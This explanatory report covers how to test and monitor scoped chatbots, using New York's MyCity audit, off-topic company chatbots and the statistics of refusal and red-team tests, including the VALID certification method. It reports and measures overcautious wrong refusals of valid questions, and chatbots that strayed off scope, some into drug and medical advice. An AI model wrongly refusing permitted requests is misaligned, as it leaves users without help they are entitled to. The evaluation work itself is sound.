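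The auditors concluded that word choice affected the replies and that people with learning disabilities or limited English might suffer most. That is plausible, but the summer camp example doesn't establish it, because the chatbot had already refused the rubbish question once and then answered it when asked again in the same words. Either wording or chance could leave someone who asks only once with an unhelpful reply, but the auditors would have needed to ask each version several times to tell the two apart.

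The agency replied that generative AI will sometimes give different responses to the same question. The auditors accepted this but cited the principle that AI systems should be reliable and consistent, from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cited no numerical limit on inconsistency from the framework, so the two sides had no agreed standard for how much inconsistency was acceptable.

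### Two disputes about the same records

In its full reply, published with the New York City Comptroller's report, the agency accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples". It said that over 95% of the chatbot's replies were accurate, week after week, and that the chatbot almost never hallucinated. The agency counted any answer from outside the city's own content as a hallucination, so even a correct answer from the model's training would have counted as one.

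The auditors objected to the way the agency had calculated accuracy. It had divided by the number of questions with a recorded reply, not by the number of questions asked. With the larger denominator, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, the system records replies to 920, and 880 of those replies are accurate:

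880 / 920 = 95.7%

880 / 1,000 = 88.0%

The lower figure is right if the 80 questions without a recorded reply were valid, because those users got no help. Leaving the questions out is reasonable if they were spam, but the audit doesn't explain what they were. It adds that the agency's rate left out replies that staff had marked as having "room for improvement".

The second dispute was about users' ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of the replies, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the agency reported that about 2.25% of all replies were rated negatively. Both sides were probably using the same 50 ratings, since 50 divided by 2,200 is close to the agency's figure.

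Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many users were dissatisfied. As the auditors pointed out, the agency's method treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. But the 71% describes only the 3% of replies that people chose to rate, and users with a complaint may be more likely to respond. The share of replies that disappointed someone could be anywhere from about 2%, if all the silent users were satisfied, to 99%, if none were. Experts could have produced a better estimate by grading a random sample of conversations.

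The auditors also recommended structured red teaming. The agency replied that it already did this and reviewed the chatbot's responses every week. It supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence, but this was too brief for the auditors to judge whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers. An organisation that expects an outside check should keep the questions, replies and grades from every test, and record which version of the system was tested.

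Early in 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget saving. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen the press reports about the chatbot. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The press tests therefore contributed to its removal, almost two years after they appeared.

### Off-topic requests to company chatbots

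Users have also checked company chatbots in less formal ways. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), an article in the customer service trade press, describes a LinkedIn post in which the restaurant chain's chatbot answered coding questions. A post on X the same month showed Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, doing much the same. According to the article, Chipotle soon stopped its chatbot from doing this, but Rufus was still going off topic.

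This evidence is weak because it consists mainly of social media posts and includes no statement from either company. The person who wrote the Chipotle post also runs a firm that the article recommends for testing chatbots. But the behaviour is easy to believe, because a general-purpose model can write code unless something stops it. Free coding help does customers little harm and mainly costs the company money. An analyst quoted in the article recommends enforcing scope in the product and not just in the prompt, which could mean adding a separate classifier.

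Medical questions are more serious. For *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, a reporter at The Information asked the chatbot of Glean, which sells AI search software, how much vodka to buy for a party. It recommended two to three bottles and also responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. Another software company's chatbot suggested a smaller dose of magic mushrooms for first-time users. Asking a few off-topic questions before launch would probably have revealed all these problems.

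### From test results to a release decision

A developer has to decide which results are good enough for release. Zhou proposes a method for regulated software that begins with six categories of risk:

1. Factual errors and omissions
2. Harmful or out-of-scope advice
3. Breaches of privacy and security
4. Bias against groups of users
5. Instability after a change to the system
6. Deliberate misuse

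Each category has its own tests. For out-of-scope advice, the developer writes a set of requests that the assistant must not fulfil and records the acceptable response to each, which may be a refusal, a safe redirection or a permitted alternative. For factual errors, experts write reference answers. A version that fails the tests does not go into use.

None of the six categories directly covers wrong refusals, the main fault the New York auditors found. A developer who followed the list literally could release an assistant that declined half of all valid questions, so wrong refusals need their own test and limit.

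Zhou advises organisations to set thresholds but doesn't recommend any, and nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. The table uses only invented numbers to show how the tenancy developer might apply the framework when considering a new model.

| Test | Limit | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-domain questions: correct | At least 90% | 91% | 94% |
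| The same 300 questions: wrongly refused | At most 4% | 3% | 5% |
| 200 out-of-domain questions: declined | At least 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 100 knowledge-base gaps: admitted | At least 80% | 82% | 85% |
| 50 attempts to extract invented personal details: leaks | None | 0 | 0 |
| 100 pairs of questions from different kinds of tenant: unequal help | At most 2 pairs | 1 | 1 |
| 100 disguised medical questions: answered | At most 5 | 4 | 3 |

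(Instability has no row of its own because comparing the last two columns tests for it.)

The new version fails because it wrongly refuses 5% of in-domain questions. It would also fail the Government Digital Service's rule that each new version of GOV.UK Chat is supposed to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on any other. But it answers only 1% of in-domain questions wrongly, compared with 6% for the current version. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the new version scores 90 points per 100 questions and the current one scores 67.

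The developer could try to reduce the wrong refusals, or release the new version as an exception and record the reason. Quietly raising the limit to 5% would be a mistake, because a limit that is raised whenever a version fails can't prevent the release of a bad one. Zhou also suggests separating the people who build the system from those who review the tests, which makes it harder to raise the limit unnoticed.

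Totals can also hide new errors. The new version answers 282 of the 300 in-domain questions correctly, nine more than before, but it might have corrected 15 answers and introduced 6 new errors. Some questions are important enough that a single wrong answer should block a release, whatever the total. How much notice a landlord must give before evicting someone is probably one of them.

People can still dispute a numerical limit if nobody has settled what it covers. New York's written standards required simple pages to respond in less than three seconds on average. The city's own tests found that opening the chatbot took more than 24 seconds. The agency argued that opening it was a complex transaction, which had a 30-second limit, but the auditors considered it a simple one. A limit on wrong refusals could cause a similar dispute unless the developer labels each test question as in-domain or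 out-of-domain before the test.

### Testing again after a change

An assistant can change without anyone editing its main code, for example when the supplier replaces the model or staff add documents. Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of important questions and past failures, known as a regression suite, and running it after any change to the model, the prompt templates, the way the search ranks passages or a large part of the documents. The developer checks whether the new replies still meet the same requirements, even if the wording differs.

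Running every test each time can be expensive, so Zhou suggests matching the tests to the size of the change. A new model supplier or a wider scope might require the full suite, including red teaming, while a minor change to the prompt might need only part of it. Skipping tests of scope after a minor prompt change seems risky, given how much one short reminder changed some models' refusals in the experiments by Lei and colleagues. A developer should repeat at least the in-domain and out-of-domain tests after any change to the prompt.

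Changes to the documents create a different problem, because the right reply may change too. Suppose the tenancy developer adds tribunal decisions to the knowledge base. The documents previously didn't answer the question about late payments and eviction, so the assistant passed by admitting that it had no answer. It should now answer, but the old test would mark the correct reply as a failure. A reference answer can also become wrong as soon as the law changes, for example on rent increases. Whoever updates the documents should check which test questions they affect and change the expected replies before running the suite.

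If a developer fixes only the wrong answers that critics have reported, the assistant will pass when someone repeats those exact questions but may still fail on similar ones. The GOV.UK Chat team avoids fixes aimed at particular questions because its assistant covers so many subjects. If a journalist finds a wrong answer about tips, the developer should add several wordings of that question to the test suite, along with related questions about wages and deductions.

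Deployed assistants can change without any announcement. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and at first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that within about two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, though it still contradicted him on other subjects. There was speculation that the administration had intervened. Tests on the first and third days would have given different refusal rates, so outside testers should record the date and time of every question and save the full reply.

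### Monitoring the live system

Tests before release use questions someone thought of in advance, while live monitoring can show what people actually ask. Zhou suggests tracking user feedback, refusal rates and question types, and raising an alert when a figure crosses a set limit.

A change in the refusal rate can have several causes. Suppose the tenancy assistant normally refuses 8% of questions and one week refuses 15%. A news story may have led people to ask about mortgages, in which case the refusals are correct, or an update may have made the assistant refuse valid questions about rent. Someone has to read a sample of the refused questions to find out.

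A developer who read only the refusals would miss the out-of-domain questions that the assistant answered. The developer also needs a random sample of answered questions, large enough to find fairly rare mistakes. If 1% of answered questions are out-of-domain, a sample of 100 will contain only one on average. The developer would find more by also reading conversations in which the best retrieved passage was a poor match, but should report these separately because they aren't typical.

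Some organisations appear to test their deployed assistants very little. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, spent six months investigating two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum decisions, one that searches policy documents and one that summarises cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the group's report, says that nobody checks the quality of the text that the policy tool generates, and that the department's experts checked 0.3% of generated summaries between April and July. The group opposes the way the Home Office uses these tools, so its account may not be neutral, but the figure is specific enough for the department to confirm or correct.

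Checking 0.3% of 100,000 replies would mean reading 300, which is enough to notice a common fault if the reviewers choose them at random. It would be a poor way to find a rare but serious fault, such as a wrong answer about an appeal deadline. For subjects like that, the developer can have the software flag every reply for review and add each confirmed mistake to the regression suite.

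## What does a passed test prove?

Even if the tenancy assistant declines all 300 out-of-domain questions in a test, it may still answer others occasionally, because 300 questions can easily miss a rare failure. The tester can calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit depends on how they chose the questions and marked the replies.

### No failures in 300 tests

Let p be the chance that the assistant answers an out-of-domain question it should decline. If the tests are independent, the chance that it declines n questions in a row is

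(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, a clean run of 300 would have a probability of only 0.2%, so a failure rate that high is hard to believe. With p at 0.5%, the probability would be 22%, so that rate remains quite possible. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all of 300 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. For the 508 attempts at misuse that GOV.UK Chat blocked, the limit would be 0.6%. If the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one in 20 sets of that many tests would finish without a failure.

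The upper limit on the failure rate falls slowly as the number of tests grows. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a failure rate of 1% by this standard takes 299 tests without a failure. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes almost 30,000. If tenants ask the assistant 1,000 out-of-domain questions a year, it could still answer about ten of them under a 1% limit. That may be acceptable if the questions are exam trivia, but not if they are about the dose of a child's medicine.

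Kaur also works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After 300 clean tests, the odds on the higher rate fall from even to

(0.99 / 0.995)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

or roughly two to nine. If the developer were instead choosing between 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds would fall only to 0.86, so the test would hardly matter.

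A developer who finds one failure in 300 questions, fixes it and then passes the same questions still can't claim the 1% limit. The first run gives a limit of about 1.6%, and the second only checks the repair, so the developer needs new questions to establish a new limit.

The GOV.UK Chat figure has a more basic problem, because the attempts came from whoever chose to try. Someone whose first trick fails will often try a small variation, and people copy tricks from each other, so the attempts weren't independent. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. If ten people made most of the 508 attempts, the evidence is closer to ten trials. The people who tried during the pilot may also have been less skilled than later attackers.

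### Error bars for small tests

Most tests produce a few failures. The usual 95% error bar for an observed rate p̂ is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a system passes every question, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if the result were certain. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about how likely each possible pass rate is and updates it with the results.

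In the tenancy developer's release table, the current version declined 196 of 200 out-of-domain questions and the new version declined 198. The Wilson intervals are 95.0% to 99.2% for the current version and 96.4% to 99.7% for the new one. The results therefore don't show that the new version is better, or that either version would meet the 97% limit on a larger set of similar questions.

Confirming a small improvement takes many questions. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing the results question by question usually reduces the number needed.

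### Why paraphrases add less than they seem to

A cheap way to make a test bigger is to reword each question. If the assistant declines one wording of a question, though, it will probably decline the next, so the second result adds less information than a result on a new question would. The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

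Here n is the total number of prompts, m is the number of wordings per question, and ρ is the correlation between results for two wordings of the same question. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all the wordings always pass or fail together. The formula comes from adding up the variation. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m results contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

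mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how much the correlation inflates the variance. With 100 questions, five wordings of each and a correlation of 0.6,

n_eff = 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 500 / 3.4 ≈ 147

In the earlier invented example, the assistant got 83% of 500 replies right. The margin of error would be 3.3 percentage points if the replies were independent, but 6.1 points if replies to different wordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.6. (The correlation in that example is about 0.54.) Adding more wordings hardly reduces the margin. At a correlation of 0.6, twenty wordings of each of the 100 questions would make 2,000 prompts, equivalent to about 161 independent ones, and the limit for any number of wordings is 100 / 0.6, or about 167.

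A clean result is also weaker evidence when the prompts are correlated. If the 300 declined prompts were 60 questions in five wordings each, using the effective sample size of 88 in the 3/n rule would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 3.4%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each question has its own failure rate. That model gives a limit of about 2.5% for this example.

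The correlation can be even higher in practice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on school mathematics problems made by changing details in templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each rule, and the correlation was about 0.9. The test was therefore equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions, and its margin of error was six times wider than if all its questions had been independent.

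Grouping doesn't always matter this much. Qiu also looked at programming tasks from 12 software projects, where tasks from the same project typically had a correlation of only about 0.03. A tester therefore has to estimate the correlation from a pilot or earlier results, ideally from the same kind of question.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models for this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The method separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles. On one set, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, the questions were more alike in difficulty but the AI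 models were less consistent on each one, so repeating or rewording questions would add more information there than on the first set. Mixed models need more assumptions about the data than simple averages, and Keller and colleagues ask testers to state them.

Testers need paraphrases to find out whether wording changes the result. But a tester who can run only 500 prompts and wants a precise refusal rate should use 500 different questions.

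### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

These calculations assume that the marking is right, but judge models sometimes count an answer as a refusal or a refusal as an answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. For refusals, it is

θ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

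The judge's reported refusal rate is p̂, and the corrected rate is θ. The judge correctly labels a share q₁ of real refusals and a share q₀ of real answers. People have to mark a sample of replies to estimate q₁ and q₀.

Suppose the judge reports that the tenancy assistant refused 92% of 1,000 out-of-domain questions. In the hand-marked sample, it recognised 99% of the refusals but only 70% of the answers, because it mistook some hedged answers for refusals. The corrected rate is

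θ = (0.92 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.62 / 0.69 ≈ 0.90

The assistant therefore answered about 10% of the questions, not 8%. The correction can also lower the rate, since a judge that misses many real refusals makes a good assistant look worse than it is.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If the hand-marked sample had 100 refusals and 100 answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% range of about 86% to 95%. Marking another 10,000 replies with the judge would narrow this range only slightly, so the developer would do better to pay people to mark more replies by hand. When q₀ and q₁ add up to little more than 1, the judge is barely better than guessing, and the correction divides by a number close to zero, which makes the result almost meaningless.

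A judge that reports no failures at all creates a special difficulty. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models in live transaction systems, points out that such a report puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently checked some replies. If they have, the 3/n rule can take the judge's misses into account. Suppose the judge catches a share s of the wrongly answered questions and reports none in n tests. The limit becomes

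p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

For 300 tests, this is 1.4% if the judge catches 70% of failures, and 5% if it catches 20%.

Using several judge models may help less than a developer would expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, though the task did not involve refusals.

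The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the hand-marked sample as in the full test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, then used them to correct its labels for 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs written by two human reviewers, a kind missing from the sample, and the paper calls the assumption of equal error rates plausible but untested. If a chatbot switches to a new model that hedges more than the old one, the judge may make more mistakes, and people should mark a fresh sample.

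### How many refused users had a valid question?

Even accurate refusal rates don't show what users will experience, because that also depends on what they ask. Suppose 5% of the questions put to the tenancy assistant are out-of-domain. It refuses 98% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of in-domain questions. Out of 10,000 questions:

- 500 are out-of-domain, and the assistant refuses 490 of them.
- 9,500 are in-domain, and the assistant refuses 475 of them.

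Of the 965 refusals, 475 go to people with a valid question, which is 49%. In general, if d is the out-of-domain share of questions, r is the refusal rate for those and w is the rate of wrong refusals, the share of refusals that are wrong is

(1 − d)w / ( (1 − d)w + dr )

The table shows how much this depends on d, with the other two rates unchanged.

| Out-of-domain share of questions | In-domain refused, per 10,000 questions | Out-of-domain refused, per 10,000 questions | Share of refusals that are wrong |
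|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 98 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 490 | 49% |
| 20% | 400 | 1,960 | 17% |
| 50% | 250 | 4,900 | 5% |

Many tests use equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain questions, as in the last row, where wrong refusals look like a minor problem. When few questions are out-of-domain, effort is probably better spent on reducing wrong refusals than on catching more out-of-domain questions. If 5% of questions are out-of-domain, refusing all of them instead of 98% would leave the share of refusals that are wrong at 49%, while halving the share of in-domain questions refused would cut it to 33%.

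*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a system's operational profile, a term from reliability engineering, as a list of the kinds of input the system receives, with the probability of each. A team can estimate the profile from a usage log. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example of how the profile affects accuracy. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Its overall accuracy would be 87% for someone who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, and 73% for someone who asked equal numbers of both.

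A developer can estimate the share of questions that are out-of-domain by labelling a random sample from the logs, though a small sample leaves a wide range. If 20 of 400 questions are out-of-domain, the Wilson interval for the share runs from 3.3% to 7.6%. The share of refusals that are wrong could then be anywhere from about 38% to 60%, even if the two refusal rates were known exactly. Before launch there are no logs, so the developer has to guess the share and should try several values. Outsiders can't do this calculation for GOV.UK Chat because its out-of-scope share is unpublished.

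### Questions that nobody can list

A tester can't draw a random sample of all questions outside tenancy law, because no complete list of them exists. They could be about drug doses, football scores, Python code, divorce, the tenancy law of Quebec or subjects that nobody has thought of yet. A tester can sample from part of this range, and the result applies only to that part. OffTopicEval's results, for example, come from short exam questions.

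Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the chance that the test happened to contain easy questions, but they can't cover kinds of question that could not have been in the test.

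Kaur likewise argues that a test with no failures on one mix of questions puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix unless something links the two. Suppose the tenancy assistant declines every exam question but answers every question about employment law. It passes a test of 300 exam questions, which puts a limit of 1% on its failure rate for such questions. If half the out-of-domain questions from real tenants are about employment law, the assistant fails on at least half of all their out-of-domain questions.

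Results can carry over badly even between two ordinary sets of questions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) had small models rate their confidence in each answer and hand over the question when it fell below a threshold. The researchers chose thresholds on school science questions, aiming to keep errors among the remaining answers to 20%. They then used the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. One Qwen model exceeded the limit by about one percentage point, but Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it by about 30, so half of the answers it kept were wrong.

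Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the test prompts had an average similarity of about 0.19 to each other and 0.06 to the real questions. The difference is partly deliberate, because the test prompts are written to resemble attacks and most real users aren't attacking anything. Ordinary users matter most for a scope test, so off-topic questions from the assistant's own log are probably the best starting point, although the log contains only what people have asked so far.

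One practical response is to divide out-of-domain questions into kinds and report each kind separately, but this makes the limits much weaker. If the tester spreads 300 questions evenly over ten kinds and the assistant declines them all, the upper limit on the failure rate for each kind is about 10%, because each had only 30 tests. Even if the tester had picked the ten kinds at random from all possible kinds, the same reasoning applied to kinds would show only that the assistant fails badly on at most 26% of them. In practice, testers choose kinds that come to mind easily, and developers have probably thought of those too.

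The result also applies only to the version tested. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method that gives a guardrail a statistical certificate, and warns that a change in the users, the attacks or the judge model can invalidate it. The 3/n limit has the same weakness. If the supplier updates the model, 300 refusals recorded before the update are evidence only about the old version.

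### A mathematical limit on what the system can write

Emde and colleagues take a different approach in their work on domain certification. Instead of sampling questions, they build a system for which they can prove that any given out-of-domain reply is very unlikely, whatever the user types. Their method, called VALID, adds a second, smaller language model, the guide model, which has learned only from text within the domain. For a tenancy assistant, that would be text about renting. The system then works as follows:

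1. The main model receives the user's question x and writes a reply y.
2. The software looks up L(y | x), the probability that the main model would write exactly this reply to this question.
3. It calculates G(y), the probability that the guide model would write the same reply. The guide model never sees the question.
4. It accepts the reply if the first probability isn't too much larger than the second:

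log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

5. Otherwise it discards the reply and asks the main model for another. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

N is the length of the reply in tokens (words or pieces of words), and k is a setting that controls how strict the check is. The allowance grows with N because the gap between the two models grows with every token.

Suppose k is 5 and the main model gives the tokens in a reply an average probability of 1/2. If the reply is about a landlord's notice, the guide model might give them an average of 1/16. The ratio is 8 per token, or 2³, so the reply passes. If the reply is about ibuprofen, the guide model might give them an average of only 1/1,024. The ratio is then 512 per token, or 2⁹, so the software rejects the reply.

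The limit on what the system can write follows from step 4. The software accepts a reply only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

so the chance that the main model writes this reply and the software accepts it is at most the right-hand side on any one attempt. With up to T attempts, the total chance is at most T times as large:

probability of reply y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

With one attempt, the limit for the ibuprofen reply is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. For the reply about notice, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit.

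The question x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every possible question, including an attack. An attacker who makes the main model more likely to explain ibuprofen doses raises L(y | x), which causes the software to reject the reply. The main model doesn't appear on the right-hand side either, so the limit still holds if the developer replaces that model but keeps the guide model and the settings. A refusal rate from a test doesn't carry over to a new model in this way. The new model could, however, change how many useful answers the system rejects.

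That number can be large. Emde and colleagues tried the method on medical questions, using Llama-3-8B as the main model. They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and the check accepted the full written answer. Without the check, the score was 73.4%. When they set the limit for each out-of-domain text in their test at 1 in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. At 1 in 10 billion, it was 47.7%, so the check rejected about a third of the answers that would otherwise have counted as correct. Allowing more attempts recovers some useful replies but raises the limit in proportion.

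The proof also limits only the probability of each text separately. A model can state the daily dose of ibuprofen in an enormous number of wordings, and the chance that it states the dose at all is the sum of the chances of every wording. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate that sum. In their example, a service gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year, and they suggest a limit of about 1 in a billion. That limit is low enough for a single text. For 1,000 different texts, the limits would add up to about 315 replies a year, though the real number could be far lower.

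The sampling problem applies here too. The formula holds for every text, but a developer has to calculate the limit for particular texts to find out whether it is low. Emde and colleagues did this for a collection of answers on other subjects, such as geography. A forbidden text that resembles medical writing could have a much higher limit than any in the collection.

Because the guide model isn't given the question, a short reply can also pass when the question is outside the domain. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a tenant who asks how often the rent can go up, but it would pass just as easily if the tenant had asked how often to take a tablet. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply, so that the guide model can recognise it.

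The limit also doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. "The landlord must give 24 hours' notice" and "The landlord need not give 24 hours' notice" use almost the same words, and a small guide model trained on tenancy text is likely to give both a relatively high probability. VALID could accept either one, so the developer would still need to check that the assistant's tenancy answers are accurate.
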